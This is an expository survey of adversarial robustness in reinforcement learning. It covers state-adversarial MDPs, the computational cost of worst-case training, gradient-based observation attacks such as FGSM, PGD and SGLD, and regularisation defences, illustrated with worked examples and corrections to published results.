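# The Computational Cost of Worst-Case Training in Reinforcement Learning, and Randomized Smoothing as an Alternative

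## Reinforcement learning under perturbed observations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. It acts on observations, such as the pixels of a video game or the joint angles of a robot, and very small changes to them can make an otherwise competent agent fail. One defence is to train the agent against the worst change an attacker could make, which requires searching for that change during training. The worst change depends on the agent's current behaviour, which every training update alters, so the search must be repeated each time. With neural networks, an exact search is rarely practical, and even approximate searches add a good deal of computation. Randomized smoothing is an alternative that avoids this search by adding random noise to the observation and averaging or voting over the results.

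### States, rewards and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then pays a reward r and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends on nothing but s and a. Rewards that arrive sooner count for more. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 expresses this, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of its return:

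r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses; π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a on seeing s. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s first and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation,

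Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. An agent that knows this function can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q-value.

A table of Q-values is impractical when the states are screens of pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a neural network to estimate Q-values. Their deep Q-network (DQN) takes the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs a Q-value for every action in one pass. The agent stores its experience in a replay memory. Each update draws a random batch from that memory and moves the network's Q-values towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

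DQN needs a short list of actions to compare. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), also handles continuous actions such as motor torques, because it trains the policy network directly. The agent runs its current policy for a while, then uses a learned value function V to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Several passes of gradient ascent over the same data then make the better actions more probable. PPO clips the objective to limit how far one batch can change the policy. Once an action's probability has moved in the favourable direction by a set fraction (20 per cent worked best in the original tests), moving it further doesn't increase the objective. Researchers are still publishing variants for language models,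 including *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

### What the attacker may change

Both kinds of agent choose actions by feeding an observation into a network, and neither has any protection against a false observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the standard formalization of this problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, containing every altered observation that an attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. The attacker picks some ŝ in B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(· | ŝ). The reward and next state still depend on the true s and the action.

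Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is slightly off, the car turns left at the wrong place and hits a wall. The error changes the reading but not the wall or the steering. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that any loss in this model comes from the agent choosing a poor action.

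The attacker knows the true state, and in the strongest attacks it also knows the agent's network, while the agent sees only ŝ. During training, the designer controls a stand-in for the attacker, so the learning update can still use true states. A real attacker appears only once the agent is in use. Zhang and colleagues also intend the attacker to represent worst-case sensor error. Ordinary models of noisy observation do not cover this setting because they fix the probability of each false reading in advance, whereas here the false readings depend on what would hurt the particular policy.

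Without some limit on B(s) the problem is trivial, since the attacker could hide the state altogether. The usual limit is a distance, and two distances recur in this field. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. If an attacker shifts one sensor reading by 3 and another by 4, the perturbation has ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) treats both cases, but most experiments use the ℓ∞ ball,

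B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε },

and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) follows the same convention. The number ε is the budget, and the attacker may spend it afresh at every step.

For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and set the attacker's budget, ε, to 1/255. The attacker can then make every pixel one grey level lighter or darker, which is hard to see. This lowered an ordinary DQN agent's average score in Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. A budget is meaningful only relative to the scale of the observation, so the Atari budget can't be compared directly with the budgets of 0.05 or 0.075 that they used against PPO in simulated robot tasks, where they normalised the state.

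The choice of norm affects which perturbations a guarantee covers. The input of Mnih and colleagues has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Shifting all of them by 1/255 gives a perturbation with ℓ2 norm 168/255, or about 0.66. An ℓ2 ball of that radius contains this faint shift of the whole screen, but also a change of a single pixel from near black to light grey. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 contains the first perturbation but not the second. A guarantee in one norm therefore does not carry over to the other without loss. This matters for smoothing, because *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) describes smoothing's guarantees as holding under the ℓ2 norm and only for the smoothed policy. Neither ball covers everything an attacker might do, and the threat model of Venkatesh and colleagues excludes attacks that alter an image's content beyond the ε-ball.

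### The max-min objective

Write ν for the attacker's rule, which assigns to each state s a false observation ν(s) in B(s). The agent's problem is then

max over π, min over ν, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with aₜ drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ)).

The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return when the attacker, knowing that policy, does the most damage the perturbation sets allow. The inner minimum is the attacker's problem. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a search over functions, since the attacker needs a perturbation for every state and tries to reduce the total reward, not only the next one.

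For a fixed policy the search breaks up state by state. Let W(s) be the return the policy can still count on from s under the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that

W(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · E[ r + γW(s′) | s, a ],

and that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to W. The false state ŝ enters only through the policy; the reward and the next state depend on the true s. With a handful of states a computer can simply try every ŝ in every B(s). With 28,224 pixel values it cannot.

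### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues use a toy environment small enough to solve by hand to show what the attacker can do. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it to the next state in the cycle S1 → S2 → S3 → S1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

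(The list of transitions in the paper's appendix contains a slip. It has action 1 leading out of S2 and S3, which contradicts the rewards and the values printed beside it. The rules above reproduce those values. They also agree with Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), who rework the example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* and have action 1 keep the agent in S3.)

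Without an attacker, the best policy is to leave S1 and stay in S2 or S3. It earns a reward of 1 at every step and has a value of 100 from any state. If an attacker shows the agent S2 when it is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, the agent stays in S1 and leaves S2 and S3. None of these actions earns a reward, so its return is 0.

An agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin at every step has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1 in each state, so its expected total reward is 50. The attacker cannot lower this total, because the agent's actions don't depend on what it observes.

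| Policy | Value from S1, S2, S3 without attack | Value under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |
| Either action with probability ½ | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

Every other deterministic policy takes one action in some states and the other action in the rest, so the attacker can always make the agent choose the wrong one and hold the return at 0. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but here randomness helps. An agent that takes action 1 with probability 0.8, whatever it observes, does better than one that flips a fair coin. Its returns from the three states are about 59, 61 and 60, and the attacker can't lower them either.

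Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the example that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from S2 and S3, which no policy can beat, but it earns nothing from S1. A policy that was best from every state would have to match those values and also earn something from S1, so it must sometimes take action 2 after seeing S1. But the attacker can show S1 when the true state is S3, where action 2 loses reward, and the policy then falls short of 100.

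They left open whether an agent with memory could escape the dilemma, and Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that it can't. An agent in S3 that repeatedly sees S1 has the same observation history as an agent that is in S1, so any history that would eventually make the second agent move would make the first move too. The dilemma can be resolved by fixing the probability of each starting state and maximising the average over those states. Kaplowitz and colleagues show that a best policy then exists for finite problems, provided the agent may use its whole history.

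Most training methods use policies without memory, and how this affects the agent's value varies by game. In a 12-decision version of the Atari game Freeway, Kaplowitz and colleagues computed a value of 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, the value was about 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did. In a small hand-built game, however, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0.

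### Perturbed actions and uncertain transitions

Robust reinforcement learning also deals with disturbances that don't alter the observation. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark, has separate modules for disturbing what the agent observes, what it does and how the environment responds. With perturbed actions, as in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the agent sees the true state and chooses a, but the environment receives a + δ, with the size of δ bounded by ε. With uncertain transitions, the agent again sees the true state but doesn't know the probabilities p(s′ | s, a). A robust Markov decision process (MDP) replaces them with an uncertainty set, such as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given a set of data, as in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case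 return over that set. To keep this tractable, researchers commonly assume that the uncertainty set is made up of a separate, independent set for each state, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also does. Zhang and colleagues recommend the robust MDP for changes in physical parameters, such as the mass or length of a robot's parts. All three problems have a max-min form, but an attacker who perturbs observations can only cause behaviour that the policy already produces for some ŝ in B(s). If the policy responds in the same way throughout B(s), such an attack has no effect, whereas a push on the motors or a heavier limb would still do harm.

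## Why the worst-case search is expensive

For each state it trains on, worst-case training has to find the observation in B(s) that harms the agent most. A single search is already hard, and training repeats it millions of times against a policy that keeps changing. Some of the harm also appears only in rewards many steps later. Choosing the policy would remain difficult even if the search took no computation.

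### Searching one perturbation set

Take a DQN agent in a state s where it prefers action a\*. The attacker wants an observation that makes some other action a look better, so the inner maximisation is

max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*),

with one such problem for each alternative action.

Trying every ŝ is infeasible. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents on single frames of 84 × 84 pixels, which have 7,056 coordinates. With a budget of one grey level, each pixel can take three values, so there are up to 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible frames to check. That number has 3,367 digits.

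The number of pixels isn't the real obstacle, though. If Q were linear in the pixels, the attacker could raise every pixel that has a positive weight in the objective, lower every pixel that has a negative one, and be finished. Neural networks are not linear. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x): they pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose that a very small network has one input pixel, and that changing it by x, between −1 and 1, does harm

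h(x) = max(0, x) + 3 · max(0, −x − 0.5).

The worst change is x = −1, with a harm of 1.5, but a search that follows the slope reaches it only if it starts below −0.5. A search that starts just above 0 ends at x = 1, where the harm is 1. Between −0.5 and 0 the function is flat, so there is no slope to follow. In non-convex problems like this one, a point can be the worst in its neighbourhood without being the worst overall. Zhang and colleagues warn that for policy networks, the gap between the worst harm nearby and the worst harm overall can be large. So a state may be unsafe even if the search finds no harmful change.

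An exact method can fix each ReLU as on or off, which makes the network linear and the maximum easy to find, and repeat this for every combination. But n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies one list of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. The attacker's question has this form, because an ℓ∞ budget sets a lower and an upper limit on each pixel, and "a scores at least as high as a\*" is a linear constraint on the output.

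The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. A final node adds up the clauses, and its value equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A fast method for finding the worst input of any network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast too, and no known algorithm does that in every case. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, so the hard cases include perturbation sets of the usual shape.

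(The proof also has to force each input to be close to 0 or 1, and the expression printed for this purpose doesn't do so. It is max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and the proof requires it to lie between 0 and ε. It does so for every x from 0 to 1, so the requirement excludes nothing. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0 repairs the step, and the result stands.)

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, delays deciding whether a ReLU is on or off for as long as it can. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still explode in the worst case, but the method has done well in practice. Katz and colleagues tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs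 often settled all the others.

The running time still rose steeply with the budget. At one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no perturbation of up to 0.01 changed the network's advice. It took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for perturbations of up to 0.1. The Atari network of Zhang and colleagues is far larger, with roughly 22,000 hidden units for an 84 × 84 frame. Even at one second per search, searching once at each of the two million states in one of their shorter PPO runs would take 23 days.

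### Repeating the search during training

Methods used in training therefore settle for an approximate search, often a fixed number K of gradient steps. Each step runs the network forwards to measure the harm and backwards to find out how the harm changes with each coordinate of ŝ. If an update uses N states, the extra cost is

N × K × (one forward and one backward pass).

Each update makes the results out of date. It also changes how the agent behaves, so the next batch contains different states.

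The published PPO settings of Zhang and colleagues show how this adds up. In each iteration the agent takes 2,048 steps in the simulator. Training then goes through those steps 10 times (10 epochs) in minibatches of 64, which makes 320 updates. The search takes 10 gradient steps per state, and training on Hopper or Walker2d, two simulated robots, lasts 976 iterations. If the search is redone for each minibatch, the total is

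2,048 × 10 × 10 × 976 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁸

extra gradient evaluations. Ordinary training of the same policy needs about 2.0 × 10⁷, so the search raises the work done on the policy network about elevenfold.

Searching once per iteration and reusing the results for all 10 epochs would cut the extra computation to a tenth. The printed pseudocode, read literally, does this. But the last of the 320 updates would then train against perturbations chosen for the policy as it was 319 updates earlier.

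| Task | Steps in the simulator | Extra gradient evaluations, one search per iteration | Extra gradient evaluations, new search for each minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper or Walker2d (976 iterations) | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| Humanoid (4,882 iterations) | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁹ |

These counts overstate the effect on running time. A graphics processor can handle the 64 states of a minibatch together, which reduces 2.0 × 10⁸ evaluations to about 3.1 million batched ones. The policy network is also small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhang and colleagues report that a 10-step search did not make training take ten times as long, because in many environments simulation takes up most of the time.

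If forward and backward passes through the policy network take a fraction f of ordinary training time, a K-step search multiplies the total by about 1 + Kf. With K = 10, training takes 1.5 times as long if f is 5 per cent, and 6 times as long if f is 50 per cent. The search therefore slows training most when the network is large or the simulator is fast. On Atari, where the networks are bigger, training took roughly 40 hours instead of 15.

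### Harm that arrives later

The search described so far evaluates a false observation by its immediate effect on the agent's choice of action. The attacker in the max-min objective minimizes the total reward, which can require a different observation. Suppose that one false reading would make a delivery robot brake, which reduces its reward by 1 immediately. Another would send it into a dead end, which doesn't change its immediate reward but reduces its reward at the next step by 10. With γ = 0.99, the dead end lowers the discounted total reward by 9.9, but a search based only on immediate reward would select the reading that makes the robot brake.

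Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma that says what the full search involves. Hold the agent's policy π fixed. From the attacker's side, the agent is then just another part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP with these parts:

- The states are the true states s.
- The actions available in s are the members of B(s).
- The reward is −r whenever the agent earns r.
- The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

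The best policy in this MDP is the most harmful attack on π. Standard results about MDPs therefore imply that, under the usual conditions, there is a deterministic attack that is the most harmful from every state.

In the three-state example, one policy leaves S1 and stays in S2 and S3. When the true state is S1, the attacker has three actions. It gets a reward of −1 for showing S1, which makes the agent leave, and 0 for showing S2 or S3, which makes the agent stay.

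The attacker's problem is an MDP, so it has a Bellman operator L, which is the right-hand side of the equation for W(s) in the previous section. Applying L to any guess at the agent's worst-case values gives a better guess. Repeating this converges because L is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most 459 rounds.

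Each round still requires computing the minimum over B(s) in every state, which is infeasible for an Atari game. Some methods instead treat the search as a second reinforcement-learning problem and train an adversary network alongside the agent.

Delayed harm can occur even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an exactly optimal policy for a small grid with a goal worth +1 and traps worth −1. An attacker that could only change the agent's observed position to a neighbouring cell repeatedly steered the agent into a trap, so the agent's undiscounted reward fell without limit.

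The difference was similar in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. An agent that earned an average reward of 5,687 without an attack still earned 1,759 when the attacker only tried to change the agent's actions as much as possible. An adversary trained to minimize the agent's total reward reduced it to −872.

The lemma assumes that the agent has no memory. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies policies with memory in the related problem of finding how far the probabilities of each observation can shift before the policy loses a given amount of value. The paper's upper bound on the cost of solving this problem is polynomial if the shift may depend on what the policy remembers, and exponential if it may not. An attacker under the second restriction is weaker but harder to analyse, because it can no longer choose the shift separately for each state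 of the agent's memory.

### Choosing the policy

In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can improve a policy one state at a time, because switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of another. This guarantee fails under attack. The attacker can show the agent the same observation in several states, and the agent's response to it affects all of them.

The failure appears in the three-state example, where always taking action 1 gives worst-case values of 0 in S1 and 100 in S2 and S3. Suppose the agent tries to escape from S1 by taking action 2 with probability 0.1 when it sees S1. The attacker never shows S1 when the agent is really there, so the value of S1 stays at 0. The attacker shows S1 in the other two states instead, and their values fall from 100 to about 16 and 8. If the agent takes action 2 with probability 0.1 whatever it sees, the value of S1 rises from 0 to about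 61, but the values of S2 and S3 fall from 100 to about 66 and 63.

Because of such trade-offs, an SA-MDP may have no stationary Markov policy (one that depends only on the current observation and doesn't change over time) that is best from every state. Maximising an average over starting states gives training a definite goal but doesn't remove the trade-offs.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that the difficulty is rare in practice. They restrict B(s) to observations whose best action matches the true state's. Under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy loses no value under attack, so it is also the best robust policy from every state. The restriction matters only within about ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the optimal Q-value jumps. They estimate that these exceptional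 states occupy a tiny volume, around εᵈ for a state with d dimensions.

That estimate fits isolated points better than it fits most control problems. Where Q is continuous, regions with different best actions meet along a boundary where those actions tie. The volume within ε of such a boundary is usually proportional to ε, not εᵈ. This volume is still small when ε is small, but an agent may have to cross these boundaries often, since its best action changes there.

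A best policy can also be hard to find, even when we know it exists. Li and colleagues' search operator is not a contraction, unlike the operator for a fixed policy. They prove that applying it repeatedly in smooth environments still comes close to the optimum, but with an error term proportional to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198ε when γ = 0.99.

Optimising the agent is hard even when the attacker is fixed. Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that the agent then faces a partially observable MDP, in which it may have to use its whole history to work out the true state. A specialised solver found a nearly perfect policy for their small grid, but such solvers can't handle problems of the size common in deep reinforcement learning. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best non-random Markov policy is NP-hard in a related model,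 where the transitions are uncertain instead of the observations. It also constructs a case in which a random policy is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall, so a method that makes small improvements could get stuck there.

Gradient training on the worst-case objective offers only a guarantee of that local kind. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, prove, under smoothness and other technical assumptions, that the average squared gradient over T policy updates is at most

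c₁/√T + c₂δ,

where δ measures the error of the inner search and c₁ and c₂ are constants. A small gradient means that the policy is close to a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best policy. More training shrinks the first term but not the term in δ. Saving computation with a cruder search therefore weakens the guarantee in a way that longer training can't repair.

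A stronger search can also reduce clean reward. Li and colleagues compared ordinary with worst-case training on four simulated robots. Worst-case training raised the lowest return under any of their attacks on all four, including from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper and from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant. But clean reward fell by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 per cent on Walker2d, 68 per cent on Ant and 72 per cent on HalfCheetah. They attribute this loss to the strongest attackers, which create many more places where training gets stuck on a robust policy that earns little.

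## Searching for the worst perturbation with gradient steps

Most approximate searches follow the gradient, the direction in which harm grows fastest from a given observation. They differ in how many steps they take and how they measure harm.

### One step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It relies on the fact that the worst perturbation of a linear function is easy to find, as Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, explain. The network's gradient at s supplies the weights of a linear approximation around s, and FGSM treats that approximation as exact:

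ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ harm(s)).

A single gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the resulting perturbation can do a lot of damage when the observation has many coordinates. Suppose a frame has 7,056 pixels whose weights average 0.05 in absolute value. Changing one pixel by 1/255 adds only about 0.0002 to the harm, but changing all of them by that amount, each in the harmful direction, adds about 1.4.

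Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ + α · sign(∇ harm(ŝₖ)) ),

where proj moves any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from s back to the limit. Zhang and colleagues attack their Atari agents in this way with steps of size α = ε/K. The default in *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library of attacks and defences, is the same step size with K = 10. A search that starts at s can't leave B(s) with these settings, and a pixel uses its full budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps.

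More steps help when the gradient changes direction along the way, but the search can still end at a local maximum that isn't the worst perturbation. In the one-pixel example of the previous section, the search finds the worst change only if it starts below −0.5. A random starting point between −1 and 1 has a 25 per cent chance of this. Ten random starts have a 94 per cent chance of finding the worst change, but they take ten times as much computation.

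### Searching with a critic

Pattanaik and colleagues convert a DQN agent's Q-values to probabilities, then choose perturbations that raise the probability of the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The drop in the preferred action's probability is an obvious measure of harm, but they object that maximizing it may only promote the second-best action, which could be nearly as good.

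Their search first uses the Q-function, or critic, to compute one gradient, which gives a direction. It then tries several random distances along that direction, checks which action the agent would take at each point, and keeps the point whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. The search therefore needs only one backward pass, plus a forward pass for each distance.

On two small control tasks, Cart-pole and Mountain Car, this attack lowered rewards more than the other attacks tested. Purely random perturbations, filtered by the critic in the same way, came second, ahead of following the gradient for the same number of steps. Random sampling can cover a space of two or four dimensions fairly well, so this ranking probably wouldn't hold for images with thousands of pixels.

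For continuous actions, the attacker wants to minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of taking, in the true state s, the action that the policy chooses from the false observation ŝ. Pattanaik and colleagues instead take the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which treats the false observation as if it were true. By this measure, a false GPS reading that places a car at the edge of a cliff has a low value even if it doesn't change how the car steers. Zhang and colleagues keep the first argument fixed at s and report that the corrected attack is more successful.

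PPO raises a further problem because it learns V(s), not Q(s, a). Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack by minimising V(ŝ), which repeats the cliff-edge mistake. On Walker2d, this attack reduced an ordinary PPO agent's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589. Their Robust Sarsa attack, which trains a new Q-function for the finished policy and uses it to guide the search, reduced the reward to 914. A search with the wrong objective can therefore fail however many steps it takes.

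### Training on attacked observations

The standard way to make an image classifier robust is to perturb each training image and keep its label. The direct equivalent in reinforcement learning is to let the agent act on attacked observations and train it on the results. Pattanaik and colleagues did this with agents they had already trained normally, and the agents earned higher rewards over a wide range of masses, lengths and other physical parameters. But they didn't test those agents on perturbed observations.

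Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents against the V(ŝ) attack, and the method failed badly. On Hopper, an agent attacked on half its training steps ended with a clean reward of 174, against 3,168 without adversarial training. Its reward under the strongest attack was 42, compared with 733 for the ordinary agent. When every training step was attacked, the clean reward fell to 6. On Walker2d, attacking half the steps reduced the clean reward from 4,620 to −11.

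The Atari results were less extreme but no more useful. In Pong, a DQN agent trained with attacks on half its frames scored 10.1 without an attack, down from a perfect 21, and still lost every point under attack. Agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which outputs a single continuous action instead of a distribution, also did poorly. On Hopper, attacking every training step reduced the reward from 3,302 to 973 without an attack and from 606 to 24 under attack.

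(For DDPG agents attacked on half their steps, the printed clean rewards and standard deviations match those of the ordinary agents to the last digit on all five tasks. This is probably a copying error, so the figures above are for attacks on every step.)

A classifier trained on perturbed images always has a correct answer to learn from, because a perturbed picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. An agent's mistakes, however, determine what it sees next, so a hopping robot that always falls on its third step never collects data about later steps. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how perturbations compound over an episode, so that a strong attack can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while a weak attack produces little robustness.

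An attack that barely affects a fully trained agent can still ruin training, as the V(ŝ) attack did on Walker2d. An agent that is still learning to walk may be much easier to disrupt.

Training on attacked observations sometimes works. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that this training recovered most of the robustness of PPO agents navigating to separate goals on a grid. In one illustrated episode under an FGSM attack, the ordinary agents reached one of four goals, while the adversarially trained agents reached all four.

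### Penalising changes in the policy

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the agent act on true observations during training. They add a penalty, or regulariser, for how much the agent's behaviour would change if the observation were false.

To see why this should help, let V(s) be the policy's value without an attack and W(s) its value under the worst attack. The total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) measures the change in behaviour. It is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one distribution into the other, and it ranges from 0 if the distributions are the same to 1 if they have no action in common. Let D be the largest such distance over all states s and all ŝ in B(s).

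If the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the lost value splits into two parts:

V(s) − W(s) = Σₐ [π(a | s) − π(a | ŝ)] · Q(s, a) + γ Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · E[V(s′) − W(s′) | s, a].

The first part is the cost of choosing differently now, and the second is the cost of further attacks later. If no reward is larger than R in size, every Q-value lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). Moving a probability of at most D from better to worse actions therefore costs at most 2RD/(1 − γ). Write Δ for the largest loss V(s) − W(s) over all states. The second part is at most γΔ, so Δ ≤ 2RD/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives

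Δ ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · D.

If an attack can't change the agent's behaviour much, it therefore can't reduce the agent's value much. Zhang and colleagues derive this result less directly, from a general bound on the difference between two policies, with the constant 2R · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term, and they correct the constant to 2R/(1 − γ)², as above. With γ = 0.99, the correction raises it from 19,802R to 20,000R.

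The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee in practice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent can't lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.005. The bound also doesn't imply that a large change in behaviour is harmful, since the actions involved may be equally good. The penalty discourages even these harmless changes, and it can also discourage sharp changes of action that the task requires.

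**The penalty for PPO.** With continuous actions, a PPO policy usually draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean μ(s) comes from the network. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2). If the standard deviations σᵢ don't depend on the state, the penalty becomes

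½ · Σₛ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²,

where i runs over the components of the action, such as the torques of a robot's motors. For example, if an attack can shift the mean of a single motor's torque by 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.02. The total variation distance is then at most 0.1, and its exact value is about 0.08.

The outer sum runs over the states in the training batch, but the theorem takes a maximum over all states. Andam and colleagues justify the substitution by proving that the average distance over the states the agent visits when it is not under attack also bounds the loss in average return.

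**The penalty for DQN.** A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the total variation distance is 0 if that action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Such a jump gives training no gradient to follow. The penalty therefore uses the Q-values themselves:

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }.

Here a\* is again the agent's preferred action in the true state, c is a small positive number, and the inner maximum is the attacker's objective from the previous section. Once a\* leads by at least c throughout B(s), the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the network.

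In both cases, training minimises the ordinary loss plus κ times the penalty, where κ is a weight the designer has to choose. The budget starts at 0 and grows to its full size during training.

### Why gradient ascent stalls

The penalties still require an inner maximisation over B(s). PGD can start from the true state for DQN but not for PPO, where the function to be maximised is a squared distance from μ(s). At ŝ = s that distance is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is also 0. A search that starts at the true state therefore stays there and gives a penalty of 0, even if some perturbation would change the policy.

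Zhang and colleagues escape with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step:

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ + η · ∇harm(ŝₖ) + √(2ητ) · ξ ), starting from ŝ₀ = s.

The harm is the squared distance in the penalty, η is the step size, ξ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise for each coordinate, and τ is a temperature that sets the amount of noise. The gradient is 0 at s, so the first step is pure noise. It moves the search to a nearby point where the gradient is not 0 and points uphill. Later noise can also move the search off other flat points and small hills.

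(The paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would send the search back down towards s. It also writes the noise in terms of an inverse temperature β = 1/τ, but lists the setting 10⁻⁵ as a "temperature parameter". As a temperature, this gives noise of about 0.0004 per step on Hopper, where the budget is 0.075. As an inverse temperature, it would give noise of about 39.)

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the released code also implemented SGLD incorrectly, and that later codebases for other methods inherited the error. The published SGLD results may therefore come from a somewhat different search from the one described.

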